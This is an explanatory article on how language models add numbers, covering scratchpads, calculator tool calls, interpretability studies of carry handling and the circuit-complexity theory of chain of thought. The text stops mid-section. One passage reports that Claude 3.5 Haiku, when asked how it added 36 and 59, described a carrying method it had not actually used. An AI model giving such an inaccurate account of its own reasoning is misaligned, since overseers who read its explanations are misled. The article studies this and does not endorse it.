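# Scratchpads and calculators as external algorithms in language-model arithmetic

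## Three ways for a language model to add two numbers

A large language model, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that continues text. Training on an enormous amount of writing gives it some ability to do arithmetic, although nobody programmed the rules into it. When a user types in an addition, the model can give the answer straight away, write out the working first, or send the sum to a calculator program and copy the result. All three methods may give the same answer, but they differ in how much of the adding the model does and in whether they would still work on longer numbers.

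The sum 4787 + 5216 = 10003 is hard for its size because every column, including any carry into it, adds up to 10 or more and passes a 1 to the next.

A model that answers directly continues the text "4787 + 5216 =" with only "10003". Any intermediate steps happen inside the network.

A model with a *scratchpad* writes intermediate results before its answer and can read them back. For this sum they might look like this:

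```
7 + 6 + 0 = 13, write 3, carry 1
8 + 1 + 1 = 10, write 0, carry 1
7 + 2 + 1 = 10, write 0, carry 1
4 + 5 + 1 = 10, write 0, carry 1
no columns left, write 1
answer: 10003
```

When the working takes the form of free prose, people usually call it a *chain of thought*.

A *tool call* is text by which the model asks an outside program to compute something and return the result. For example, the model might write `calculator(4787 + 5216)`. Software around the model recognises the format, runs the calculator and inserts 10003 into the text, and the model continues from there. The calculator does the adding, but the model still has to pick out the sum, write the right digits and sign, and state the result. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) note that tools in general calculate correctly, but the model has to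 identify and construct every operation and can make a mistake each time.

The method a model uses to add can greatly affect its accuracy. Kreitner and colleagues gave GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, 500 additions and subtractions using numbers of up to 15 significant digits, including decimals. At the minimal reasoning setting, GPT-5 produced about 21 tokens per problem (tokens are the pieces in which a model reads and writes text) and got 76.6% of the answers exactly right. At the maximal setting, it produced 3,779 tokens on average and got 98.4% right. The four other models tested at both settings also improved, Qwen3 the most, from 64.4% to 92.0%. The researchers forbade calculators in the prompt but could not see what the closed models did internally, so they treat those models' scores as upper bounds. GPT-5's average at the maximal setting is also far more than the perhaps few hundred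 tokens needed to write a line of working for each column.

### Tokens, layers and passes

A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a group of digits. Developers choose how a model's tokeniser splits numbers. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) lists Qwen, PaLM and the early Llama models among those that give every digit its own token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. Single-digit tokenisers split 4787 into 4|7|8|7. Three-digit tokenisers generally group digits from the left, which gives 478|7.

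That second scheme is awkward because a token's place value depends on the length of the number, as *IGC* (2025), a paper on building a calculator into Llama 3.1, describes. The token 478 stands for 478 on its own, 4,780 in 4787 and 478,000 in 478712.

Inside the network, each token becomes a long list of numbers, and these lists go through a stack of *layers*. Each layer updates the list at every position, using information from earlier positions in the text. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software picks one. A single run from input to next token is called a *forward pass*. It uses the same number of layers for 2 + 2 as for 4787 + 5216.

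The model then adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs again on the result. With single-digit tokens, writing "10003" takes five passes, and each pass after the first has the earlier digits as input. Scratchpads rely on this loop. Once the model has written "carry 1", every later pass can use that 1. Writing more also takes more passes, so a longer sum can get more computation.

### Why the first digit comes too early

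A model that answers directly also runs several forward passes, one for each token of the answer. The problem is the order in which it produces the digits.

In 4787 + 5216, the three left-hand columns (4 + 5, 7 + 2 and 8 + 1) each add up to 9, so each carries only if it receives a carry from the right. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) defines a carry chain as a run of such columns. Here the 7 + 6 in the units column starts a carry that passes through all three, and the answer is 10003. If the 6 were a 2, nothing would carry and the answer would be 9999, so the first digit would be 9 instead of 1. A model that writes from left to right has to produce that first digit in its first pass, before it has written anything about the units column.

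Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, describe a mismatch between models, which write from left to right, and standard addition, which runs from right to left. Their example is 147 + 255 = 402, where the first digit of the answer, 4, depends on the 7 + 5 at the end.

Most of the difficulty goes away if the model reverses the order, writing the units digit first and working leftwards. *The Confidence Shortcut* points out that the digit just written then reveals the carry. If the digits in a column sum to 9 and the answer digit is 0, a carry came in and another went out; if the answer digit is 9, there was no carry. Each new digit therefore depends only on its own column and the one to its right, however long the chain of carries. A scratchpad provides the same benefit more simply, by having the model write the carry down.

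Larger tokens don't remove the problem. With three-digit tokens the answer is 100|03, so the first pass has to produce "100", which still depends on the 7 and the 6 in the last token of each addend. The tokens also no longer line up: 478 and 521 cover the thousands, hundreds and tens, while 100 starts one place further left. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) reports that with this sort of misalignment, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell to 8.25% on additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers whose answer was longer than either addend. Adding commas in the usual places, which forces the tokeniser to group digits from the right, raised accuracy on a mixed set of sums from 75.6% to 97.8%. These figures are for a March 2023 version of the model and are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that the grouping of digits can greatly affect accuracy on the same sums.

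Direct addition is still possible. Both addends are in view before the model writes the first answer digit, so it has the information it needs, but its layers must still work through the chain of carries. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small network from scratch to add n-digit numbers and verified the algorithm it learned, including its handling of rare edge cases. That a network can learn this when trained for addition doesn't show that a general-purpose model has learned it from text.

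### Heuristics and general procedures

A *heuristic* here is a rule that favours certain answers for certain inputs but isn't correct for all inputs by itself. Baeumel and colleagues give the example of a one-digit lookahead, which predicts the carry into a column from the two digits in the column immediately to its right. The rule predicts a carry if those digits sum to 10 or more and no carry if they sum to 8 or less. If they sum to 9, the prediction is a guess.

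On random numbers, this rule gets any one carry right about 95 times in 100, because it has to guess only when two digits sum to 9, which happens for ten of the hundred possible pairs. (Baeumel and colleagues weight the nineteen possible sums equally and arrive at 97.4%.) On 4787 + 5216 it usually fails, since it has to guess each of the first three digits of the answer, and all three guesses are right only one time in eight. A test made of random sums would barely reveal this weakness. Real models may also combine many smaller rules. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) attributes most of the direct arithmetic in the models studied to a "bag of heuristics", one of which favours results between 150 and 180 when a subtraction lands in that range.

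An *algorithm* is a finite list of definite instructions that leaves nothing to judgement. The schoolbook method for addition is one:

1. Line the two numbers up at the right and fill any gaps on the left with zeros. Set the carry to 0 and start at the units column.
2. Add the two digits in the column and the carry.
3. Write the last digit of that total under the column. The new carry is 1 if the total is 10 or more, and otherwise 0.
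4. If there is another column to the left, move to it and go back to instruction 2.
5. If there isn't, write the carry in front when it is 1, and stop.

If *a* and *b* are the digits in a column and *c* is the incoming carry, the total is *T* = *a* + *b* + *c*. The digit to write is *T* mod 10, the remainder after dividing by 10, and the outgoing carry is ⌊*T*/10⌋, the whole number of tens.

Instructions 2 and 3 together form the *unit step*, the smallest operation that the procedure repeats. Each of the two digits has ten possible values and the carry has two, so there are 200 cases. The list doesn't specify how to get from 7 + 6 to 13, but a memorised table is enough. The rest of the procedure is bookkeeping: keeping the carry, moving one column left, and recognising when no columns remain.

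Those five instructions are a *general procedure*, meaning one finite set of instructions that gives the right answer for inputs of every length. A printed table of all sums of two four-digit numbers, with the instruction to look up the right entry, is also an algorithm, but it isn't general because it has no entries for five-digit numbers. Perfect accuracy on four-digit sums therefore can't by itself show that a model has a general procedure. Reliance on heuristics for single digits doesn't rule one out either, because a model that does its unit steps with a patchwork of rules could still follow the five instructions correctly, provided that the rules cover all 200 cases and the model does the bookkeeping correctly.

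### Describing, matching and executing

People say that a model "uses" the schoolbook method, and they may mean any of three things by it, each needing its own evidence.

The weakest of the three ways is for the model to describe the procedure. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Claude's developer Anthropic, examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59 without written steps. The model used parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the answer and another computing the last digit exactly, which then combined to give 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the standard method of carrying the 1, which is a correct way to add the numbers but not the way it had added them. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of adding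 without such a guide.

A stronger claim is that the model's output *matches* the procedure, meaning that the two agree on the cases someone has checked. Claude's 95 matches the schoolbook method, and so does the output of the lookahead rule on most sums. Written working can also match line by line, which is better evidence than a matching answer alone because each line is another place where the two could disagree. But a model could in principle arrive at 10003 early and then write correct-looking lines to fit it.

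A model *executes* the procedure when it goes through the steps, using the result of each in the next, until it reaches the answer. We can test this by changing the carry at the end of the hundreds line in the scratchpad above from 1 to 0 and letting the model continue. If it is executing the procedure, it will compute the thousands column as 4 + 5 + 0 = 9, with no final carry, and answer 9003. This sum is wrong, but it follows from the edit. If the model ignores the edited line and still answers 10003, it got the answer some other way. That answer is correct, but 9003 would be more useful to an observer who wants to learn from the written steps.

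### Where the idea came from

Early large language models often failed at adding longer numbers when they answered without written steps. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which answered sums directly after seeing some solved examples in its prompt. It got every two-digit addition right, about 80% of three-digit additions and 25.5% of four-digit ones; for five digits, *a survey on GPT-3* (2022) gives 9.3%. Only 17 of 2,000 three-digit additions appeared in the training data, so memorized sums explain little of the success. The wrong answers often left out a carried 1. *Show Your Work* (2021), by Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, attributed such failures partly to requiring the whole calculation in one forward pass, with a fixed number of layers and no way to spend more computation on a harder problem. It proposed leaving the network unchanged and letting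 it write intermediate steps in a "scratchpad"; the worked example for addition was 29 + 57, with the carry recorded on each line. *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction* (2022) tested GPT-3 on additions of up to 30 digits, using direct answers, detailed written steps and calls to small programs.

Models have improved greatly since then, and most would get 4787 + 5216 right in a single forward pass, with a scratchpad or with a calculator. It is harder to say how they get it right. We first need to know what, if anything, a single forward pass lacks when a sum needs a long chain of carries. Then we can tell what a scratchpad or calculator has to supply, and whether the model plus its written steps amounts to a general procedure or a longer string of heuristics. This matters for interpreting test scores, because a score of 98% may be partly due to the scratchpad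 or calculator. It also matters to anyone who monitors a model by reading its working, because they need to know whether that working produced the answer.

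## What a single forward pass does with a sum

Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 was wrong, so researchers who want to know how a model adds without written steps have to look inside the network. Several groups have done this since 2024, and they describe what they found as a bag of rules, a rough estimate joined to an exact last digit, a set of rotating dials, or a separate process for each digit.

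Each layer of the network has *attention heads*, which copy information from one position in the text to another, and an *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron), which works on one position at a time and contains thousands of *neurons*. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the list of numbers at its position and adds a fixed pattern of its own to that list. The stronger the response, the larger the addition. Some of these additions raise the score of particular next tokens, such as 158. The token with the highest score is the most likely to come next.

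### Finding the parts that matter

Nikankin and colleagues studied four models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used four-token prompts, such as "226 − 68 =", and looked for the *circuit*, the smallest set of the model's parts that does the task.

The researchers mainly used *activation patching*. This method first runs the model on one sum, say "21 + 17 =", and records each part's output. It then runs the model on "226 − 68 =", but replaces one part's output with the recorded one. If 158 becomes less likely and 38 more likely, that part matters. Repeating this for every part, over many sums, gives a map of the calculation.

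In Llama 3 8B, six attention heads were enough for addition, subtraction or division, while multiplication needed twenty. Three of the heads are used in all four operations. Each copies one token (the first number, the operator or the second number) to the last position, where the MLPs in the second half of the network work out the answer. The researchers confirmed this with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to recover a value from the network's internal activations. It could recover the correct answer reliably only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

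To check that they had found most of the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of everything outside it with its average over many sums, which removes information about the current sum. The circuit alone kept 96% of the correct answer's score, measured against a network with every part averaged out (a *faithfulness* of 0.96). About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later MLPs were enough to get the sums right.

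### How 226 − 68 becomes 158

The first layer adds facts about each number. In Llama 3 8B, one neuron in that layer responds to numbers above 100, such as 226, and another responds to numbers ending in 8, such as 68. The attention heads copy the numbers and these facts to the last position, where later neurons continue the computation.

One of these later neurons favours results between 150 and 180, which leaves 31 candidates. Other neurons respond to digit patterns in the result. A rule for results ending in 8 would reduce the candidates to 158, 168 and 178, and a rule for a 5 in the tens place would leave only 158. These last two rules illustrate a type that the researchers found, but they didn't publish a full list for this sum. Some neurons respond to only one of the numbers, for instance when the first is even. They often supply information to later neurons instead of favouring an answer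 directly. Many neurons each give 158 a little support, so it ends up with the highest score even though no single neuron produces it.

Nikankin and colleagues sorted the rules into a few types, such as ranges, remainders, digit patterns and equal operands. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91% fitted at least one type. The criterion was loose, since a neuron counted as following a rule if the rule covered at least 60% of the sums it responded to most. The researchers also chose the types by looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that this could impose human categories on the model.

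The knockout tests are better evidence because they show how the neurons affect the answer. When the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the sums that the rule covers fell by 29% on average, from 95%. Accuracy on other sums fell less. Each sum relies on several types of rule at once, so accuracy didn't fall to zero. In a second test, the researchers switched off the neurons whose rules applied to a particular sum. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply.

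The researchers also asked why the model sometimes gets a sum wrong. It had applicable rules for these sums, and on average more neurons applied to them than to the sums it got right. But together those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support, which wasn't enough to produce it.

These findings come from experiments on small numbers. Most used operands from 0 to 300, and every operand and result had to fit in one token, which limits results to about 1,000 for Llama 3 and 520 for the other two models. The running example, 4787 + 5216, is well outside that range. The models are also now old. The researchers note that models with single-digit tokens might work differently.

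### Rough size and last digit

Rules that are individually vague can still determine an answer exactly if they fit together well. In Anthropic's trace of 36 + 59, for example, one path handles the rough size and another handles the last digit. The blogger ht0324, in a review of the research, mentions a unit of internal activity that works like an entry in a memorised table, responding to inputs ending in 6 and 9 and promoting outputs ending in 5.

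Suppose the rough path only establishes that the sum is between 88 and 97. Only one of those ten numbers, 95, ends in 5. This method skips the step that Claude described, carrying a 1 from the units to the tens, because the estimate of the size already includes the effect of the carry.

The method becomes harder to use as the numbers grow, because the estimate still has to be accurate to within ten. For 4787 + 5216, it would have to distinguish 10003 from 9993, a difference of one part in a thousand. The first digit is even harder to get right, because it depends on whether the sum reaches 10000, and the sum is only 3 above that.

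*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports parts similar to Claude's in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where individual neurons track the last digit of a sum, its tens digit, or whether it is even. The test set was all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so the results don't cover longer sums.

### Numbers on dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose a single method behind sums of this size. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 10,000 sums and found that the models represent a number *a* roughly as nine values. One is *a* itself. The other eight are the pairs

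cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*)  for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each pair gives the position of a hand on a dial with *T* marks. Together with the straight line for *a*, these positions trace a helix.

To add on a dial, turn the hand by the first number and then by the second. On the ten-mark dial, 36 puts the hand at 6, and 59 moves it nine marks further, past the top to 5. On the hundred-mark dial the hand goes to 36 and then to 95. Again there is no carry, because each dial turns by the whole number. In terms of angles, the calculation uses the identity

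cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

and a similar one for the sine.

The hundred-mark dial alone would be enough if the model could read it perfectly. But its marks are only 3.6 degrees apart, while those on the ten-mark dial are 36 degrees apart and much easier to distinguish in a noisy network. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models use several dials for this reason.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* describes a patching test in GPT-J that replaced the real representation of the first number, *a*, with a nine-value helical fit. At the best layer, this raised the score of the correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real representation and 3.09 for a fit of the same size built from powers of *a*. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, brought the helices for the two numbers to the last position. MLPs 14 to 18 then built a helix for the sum,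 and MLPs 19 to 27 turned it into an answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that combines two helices into one, so they have evidence of its inputs and outputs but only a hypothesis about the trigonometry in between. The helix also explained less of Llama's behaviour than that of the other models, and they allow that it may be one method among several.

The range is limited too. GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, so it appears to represent three-digit numbers differently. It got 80.5% of sums up to 99 + 99 right in Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests, but only 23% of additions in Nikankin and colleagues' tests, which went up to 300. The prompts also differed, and Kantamneni and Tegmark's included extra instructions, so the range of numbers may explain only part of the drop. Still, a method that worked equally well for any number shouldn't lose this much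 accuracy from one more digit.

### A separate process for each digit

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, studied three-digit sums and found something closer to column addition. They searched for neurons whose activity depends on the pair of digits in one place, and grouped them into units, tens and hundreds circuits. They then inserted one circuit's activity from one sum into another, such as the units activity from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578. If the circuits are independent, only the last digit of the answer should change, giving 573.

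In Llama 3 8B, swaps of this kind changed the answer to exactly the predicted one in 51% of additions for the units digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates for the 70-billion-parameter version were about half as high. This is good evidence that the models use partly separate circuits for each digit, though the circuits were large and together included 60% of the neurons in the average layer. The models read and write these numbers as single tokens, so their input doesn't force them to treat the digits separately.

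The main experiments used only sums without carries, which leaves out the hard part of addition. In a follow-up, the researchers inserted the units activity from 347 + 415 = 762 into 347 + 231 = 578. In the first sum, 7 + 5 makes 12, so a circuit that also handled the carry would change the second answer to 582. The model shifted mainly towards 572, so the units circuit evidently supplies the 2 and the carry comes from somewhere else. The source of the carry has been hard to find. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) report that the best candidate inside Llama 3.1 8B behaved as expected in only 65% of tests.

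### Looking one column ahead

Models with single-digit tokens must write the first digit of a sum before the others, which makes their treatment of carries easier to study. *Modular Arithmetic* includes one such model, Gemma 2 9B. When it wrote the hundreds digit, it had a large hundreds circuit, a tens circuit that soon faded, and no units circuit.

In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel and colleagues tested the one-digit lookahead rule on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, using sets of 100 three-digit additions. Both models were reliable on the first digit when the tens digits alone determined whether to carry into the hundreds, as in 252 + 163 or 231 + 124. As the rule predicts, they struggled when the tens digits summed to 9, both when a carry arrived from the units (246 + 155) and when none did (256 + 142). Probing results also fit the rule, since a probe could recover the units digit of the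 answer less than 24% of the time while the models wrote the first digit.

That figure is still above the 10% expected from guessing. The models' accuracy on the first digit of ordinary sums ranges from 94.6% to 98.0% depending on the model and prompt, which is also mostly a little better than the 95% that the rule would achieve. So the rule describes these models well, but they may have some weak information about the columns further right.

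In 4787 + 5216, the rule leaves the model to guess three carries. A model that guessed "no carry" each time would omit the leading 1 and write 9 for both the thousands and hundreds digits. For the tens digit, the lookahead reaches 7 + 6 and correctly predicts a carry, which gives 0. The units digit is 3, so the answer would be 9903.

Such errors have a recognisable form, which *The Shape of Addition*, a 2026 study of how models represent sums internally, uses to infer what went wrong. It treats a digit that is one too low as a missed carry and a digit that is one too high as a carry added where none was needed. This inference assumes that the model adds the two digits in each column correctly, so only the carry can be wrong.

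The lookahead rule also explains why adding more numbers is harder. With four numbers, the carry can be anything from 0 to 3, and it may be uncertain when a column's digits add up to a number ending in 7, 8 or 9. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits total 28, so the carry into the hundreds is 2 or 3 depending on the units. Baeumel and colleagues found that accuracy on the first digit fell as the number of operands grew, much as the rule predicts.

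Such a short lookahead is more likely a result of training than of the network's design, since a fixed number of layers can in principle work out a whole chain of carries at once. Training on random sums would rarely reward a longer lookahead. In these sums, the next column leaves the carry undecided one time in ten, the next two columns together one time in a hundred, and the next three, as in 4787 + 5216, about one time in a thousand.

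Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) give a more general version of this explanation in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*. They argue that models learn greedily, first picking up the patterns that link an output digit to the fewest input digits and only later adding more complex ones. In multiplication, models quickly learned the first and last digits of the product but had trouble with the middle ones, where the simplest shortcuts work less well.

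A model can learn to carry when its training requires it. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small model trained only on multiplication, with a space before each digit of the answer. The model used the space to represent the carry into the next digit. The paper suggests that large general-purpose models lack a systematic carry because their training data never required them to learn one.

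### Does this count as an algorithm?

Any trained network follows an algorithm in a loose sense, since it performs a fixed series of calculations, such as adding up the support from 3,200 rules and picking the highest total. When Nikankin and colleagues deny that models use an algorithm, they mean that no single coherent method covers all the sums.

The researchers' best evidence is the way the models fail. When they get a sum wrong, the right answer has received slightly too little support, which can happen with a collection of overlapping rules but not with the schoolbook method. Pythia's training history also fits this explanation. The rules accumulated gradually between training steps 23,000 and 143,000, and the researchers found no sign of a different method at any point. If the model had discovered a compact procedure, one might expect a more sudden change.

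The best argument on the other side starts from the fact that adding angles on the dials is correct for every pair of numbers, including pairs that never appeared in training, and follows the same rule each time. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), which defends the idea that an AI system can understand things, describes the addition circuit in Llama 3.1 8B as a general and reliable algorithm. On this view, it doesn't matter that the method consists of parallel parts that are each ambiguous, because together they determine one answer. Noise doesn't matter much either, since a person who sometimes forgets to carry is still using the schoolbook method.

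The two sides may be describing some of the same neurons. A neuron that responds to even results is a heuristic in one account and a reading of the result modulo 2 in the other. *Modular Arithmetic* similarly suggests that the heuristics may be fragments of digit circuits. In a small, informal check, it found a neuron for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds circuit and a neuron for even results in the units circuit, as one would expect if that were true.

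For sums that fit in one token, it is defensible to call the model's method an "algorithm", but the case will be incomplete until someone isolates the step that does the adding. The case is strongest for GPT-J and weaker for Llama, the model that *A Polyphonic Conception* relies on.

None of this amounts to a general procedure, which has to work for numbers of every length. The largest dial has only a hundred marks, so to add 4787 and 5216 a model needs another mechanism to pass carries between tokens. In the models with single-digit tokens that Baeumel and colleagues examined, this mechanism seems to reach about one digit ahead. The evidence for a general method that works across tokens is poor.

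### Newer and larger models

In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) studied when an answer forms in two older models, GPT-NeoX-20B and GPT-2 XL. They converted the network's state after each layer into a provisional next token. For sums up to 99, GPT-NeoX ranked the right answer first by about layer 32 to 34, out of 44. For sums up to 520, the answer emerged around layers 35 to 40 and became the clear favourite only in the last layer. On calculations with three numbers, accuracy was 12% or less.

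These details can't be assumed to hold for the frontier models of 2026. The experiments above cover small and mid-sized open models, one open model with 70 billion parameters, and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Activation patching requires access to a network's internals, which companies don't usually give outsiders for their leading models. A frontier model might have a longer lookahead, a proper internal carry, or just a larger and better-tuned set of rules.

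Kreitner and colleagues found that GPT-5 got 76.6% of long sums right with almost no written steps, but any of these mechanisms could produce such a score. A more informative test would use pairs of sums that have the same length but differ in how far the model has to look ahead. A model that looks ahead one digit can solve 4787 + 6326 without guessing, because every column sums to at least 10, but it has to guess three times on 4787 + 5216. A model that did equally well on both sums in many such pairs, including pairs with much longer carry chains, would need a better mechanism than those found so far.

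## What writing steps down adds in principle

The short lookahead in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B probably comes from their training. If so, better training could make the scratchpad unnecessary, at least for addition. But some calculations may be beyond any network with a fixed number of layers, however well it is trained, and those would need written steps or a calculator.

Theorists treat *expressiveness* and *learnability* as separate problems. Expressiveness is whether any setting of a network's weights would give the right answers, however hard that setting might be to find. Learnability is whether training on examples would find such a setting.

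### Circuits of fixed depth

The usual way to study expressiveness is to compare the network with a circuit. A circuit consists of gates, each of which computes a simple yes-or-no function of its inputs, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, has a fixed number of layers, so it resembles a circuit that can get wider for longer inputs but not deeper. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, define the four classes of problem that matter here:

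- **AC⁰** contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates. A gate can take any number of inputs, but the number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input's length *n*, for example as *n*² or *n*³.
- **TC⁰** adds the MAJORITY gate, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. This allows the circuit to count.
- **NC¹** allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of *n*, though each gate takes at most two inputs.
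- **P** contains every problem that an ordinary computer program can solve in a polynomial number of steps.

TC⁰ contains everything in AC⁰ and some problems that AC⁰ lacks, such as deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s. NC¹ contains all of TC⁰. Nearly all complexity theorists believe that NC¹ is strictly larger, but nobody has proved it, and several results below depend on this assumption.

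### Adding without a chain of steps

The schoolbook method passes the carry along one column at a time, so a circuit that copied it would have to be as deep as the number is long. Hardware designers avoid this with a method called carry lookahead. Number the columns from the right, starting at 0, and define two facts about each column *i* that depend only on its own two digits:

- *g*(*i*) is true if the digits sum to 10 or more, so the column generates a carry by itself.
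- *p*(*i*) is true if they sum to exactly 9, so the column passes on, or propagates, any carry it receives.

If *c*(*i*) is the carry into column *i*, then

*c*(*i* + 1) = *g*(*i*) or (*p*(*i*) and *c*(*i*)).

This still looks like a chain, because each carry refers to the one before it. But we can replace *c*(*i*) with its own formula and keep going until only *g* and *p* are left. For the carry out of a four-digit sum, with no carry into the units column, this gives:

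```
c(4) = g(3)
       or (p(3) and g(2))
       or (p(3) and p(2) and g(1))
       or (p(3) and p(2) and p(1) and g(0))
```

In other words, there is a final carry if some column generates one and every column to its left passes it on.

In 4787 + 5216, the columns from right to left sum to 13, 9, 9 and 9. So *g*(0), *p*(1), *p*(2) and *p*(3) are true and the other *g* values are false. The last line of the formula is true, so *c*(4) is true and the answer starts with 1. The same formula gives a carry into each of the three columns of nines, so each sums to 10, and the answer is 10003. If the 6 were a 2, no column would generate a carry, so every line of the formula would be false.

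The one-digit lookahead rule that fits Mistral and Gemma amounts to the first line of this formula, plus a guess whenever *p*(3) is true.

A circuit can compute all the *g* and *p* values at once, then all the ANDs, then the ORs, and finally the digits. Longer numbers need more ANDs (5,050 terms to get every carry for two 100-digit numbers) but no more stages, so addition is in AC⁰.

Li and colleagues prove that transformers of fixed depth can solve every problem in AC⁰ without written steps, even if their internal numbers have a fixed number of bits. Addition is one of these problems, so for any length of sum there is a network that gets the first digit right in its first pass. But the proof allows the network to get wider as the numbers get longer and to have different weights for each length, so it doesn't establish a single procedure that works for every length.

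### Calculations that resist flattening

A digit of a product can depend on many smaller products, but a circuit can compute these in parallel and then add them. Li and colleagues note that multiplying two *n*-bit numbers and adding *n* such numbers are both in TC⁰.

The difficulty starts when each step works on the previous result and no step makes the earlier ones irrelevant. Carries aren't like this, because any column that doesn't sum to 9 determines its outgoing carry regardless of the incoming one. But when someone shuffles five cups repeatedly, each shuffle starts from wherever the last one left the cups, so you can't skip any. Deciding whether *n* shuffles return every cup to its starting place is *NC¹-complete*, meaning that it's in NC¹ and at least as hard as every other problem in NC¹.

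Nested arithmetic has the same problem. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied bracketed expressions calculated modulo a prime, so that every intermediate result fits in one token. This removes the difficulty of long numbers and leaves only the nesting. They prove that evaluating such expressions is at least as hard as any problem in NC¹.

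It follows that for any fixed number of layers and any polynomial limit on the width, there is some expression length *n* at which no transformer answering directly gets every answer right. This assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, and that the network's internal numbers have a number of bits proportional to log *n*. Feng and colleagues prove the same for systems of linear equations.

They also prove that a very small transformer is enough if it writes out the steps. It needs five layers with five attention heads each, and its width doesn't depend on the length of the expression, although the size of its weights may. At each step it carries out one operation and copies the rest. Modulo 11, the working might look like this:

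```
((3 + 4) × 2 − 5) × 6
= (7 × 2 − 5) × 6
= (3 − 5) × 6
= 9 × 6
= 10
```

Each line goes back into the bottom of the network as input, so the next operation can use all five layers again. The effective depth of the calculation therefore grows with the number of lines. Li and colleagues use the same idea to show that *T* written steps can reproduce any circuit with about *T* gates. Each token records the output of one gate. Attention fetches the two values that the next gate needs, and the MLP combines them to produce the next token.

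### How many steps it takes

A few extra steps don't help much. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power grows with the number of steps:

| Written steps for an input of *n* tokens | What a transformer of fixed depth can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most the problems that need memory proportional to log *n* |
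| About *n* | Everything a finite-state machine can do, and more |
| A polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

(A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. One that adds from right to left needs two states, for carry and no carry.)

Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete reasoning problem that a logarithmic number of steps would help solve. Li and colleagues proved that, for models with somewhat simpler internal numbers, that many steps add nothing to a direct answer. A scratchpad with one line per column is in the third row of the table.

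These results also depend on the number of bits in the network's internal numbers growing with the logarithm of the combined length of the input and the written steps. For the positive results, Merrill and Sabharwal also assume an idealised form of attention, split equally among the best-matching positions, and a slightly generalised version of the usual normalisation. The limits don't require these last two assumptions.

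The proof of the positive results has the transformer imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, explains that the written tokens record the machine's state and tape, and that the network adds up the machine's past movements to find its current position. The same weights work for every input length, although the precision must grow with the length. So, at least in this idealised form, there is a transformer that executes the schoolbook method on numbers of any length.

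Given the conjecture about TC⁰ and NC¹, these theorems show that a scratchpad is necessary for sufficiently long nested expressions and sequences of shuffles. They don't show that one is necessary for a single addition or multiplication. They also don't specify the length at which direct answers fail, and a network with a hundred layers may well evaluate a modest expression in one pass.

### Extra guidance or extra computation?

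Written steps could help a network by showing it during training which intermediate results to compute, and by giving it more computation when it answers. Li and colleagues separated these two effects by training some small transformers with "hints". These networks had to predict the intermediate results as well as the answer, but never got those results back as input.

Results on two tasks matched the theory's predictions. On shuffles of five elements, networks without written steps mostly stayed at about 20% accuracy, the rate for guessing one of five positions, and hints made little difference. Networks that wrote the steps solved the task. On sums modulo 7, which are in TC⁰, even shallow networks with hints did well at moderate lengths, though written steps still worked better on long sequences.

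Feng and colleagues' experiments are harder to interpret. On expressions with four to six operators, three-layer transformers were almost perfect when they wrote out steps, while networks of three to five layers that answered directly did much worse. The theorem applies only to sufficiently long expressions, and six operators is very short, so the networks that answered directly may have been able to represent a correct method but failed to learn it.

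### Why ordinary training fails at multiplication

Multiplication gives a clearer case. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers.

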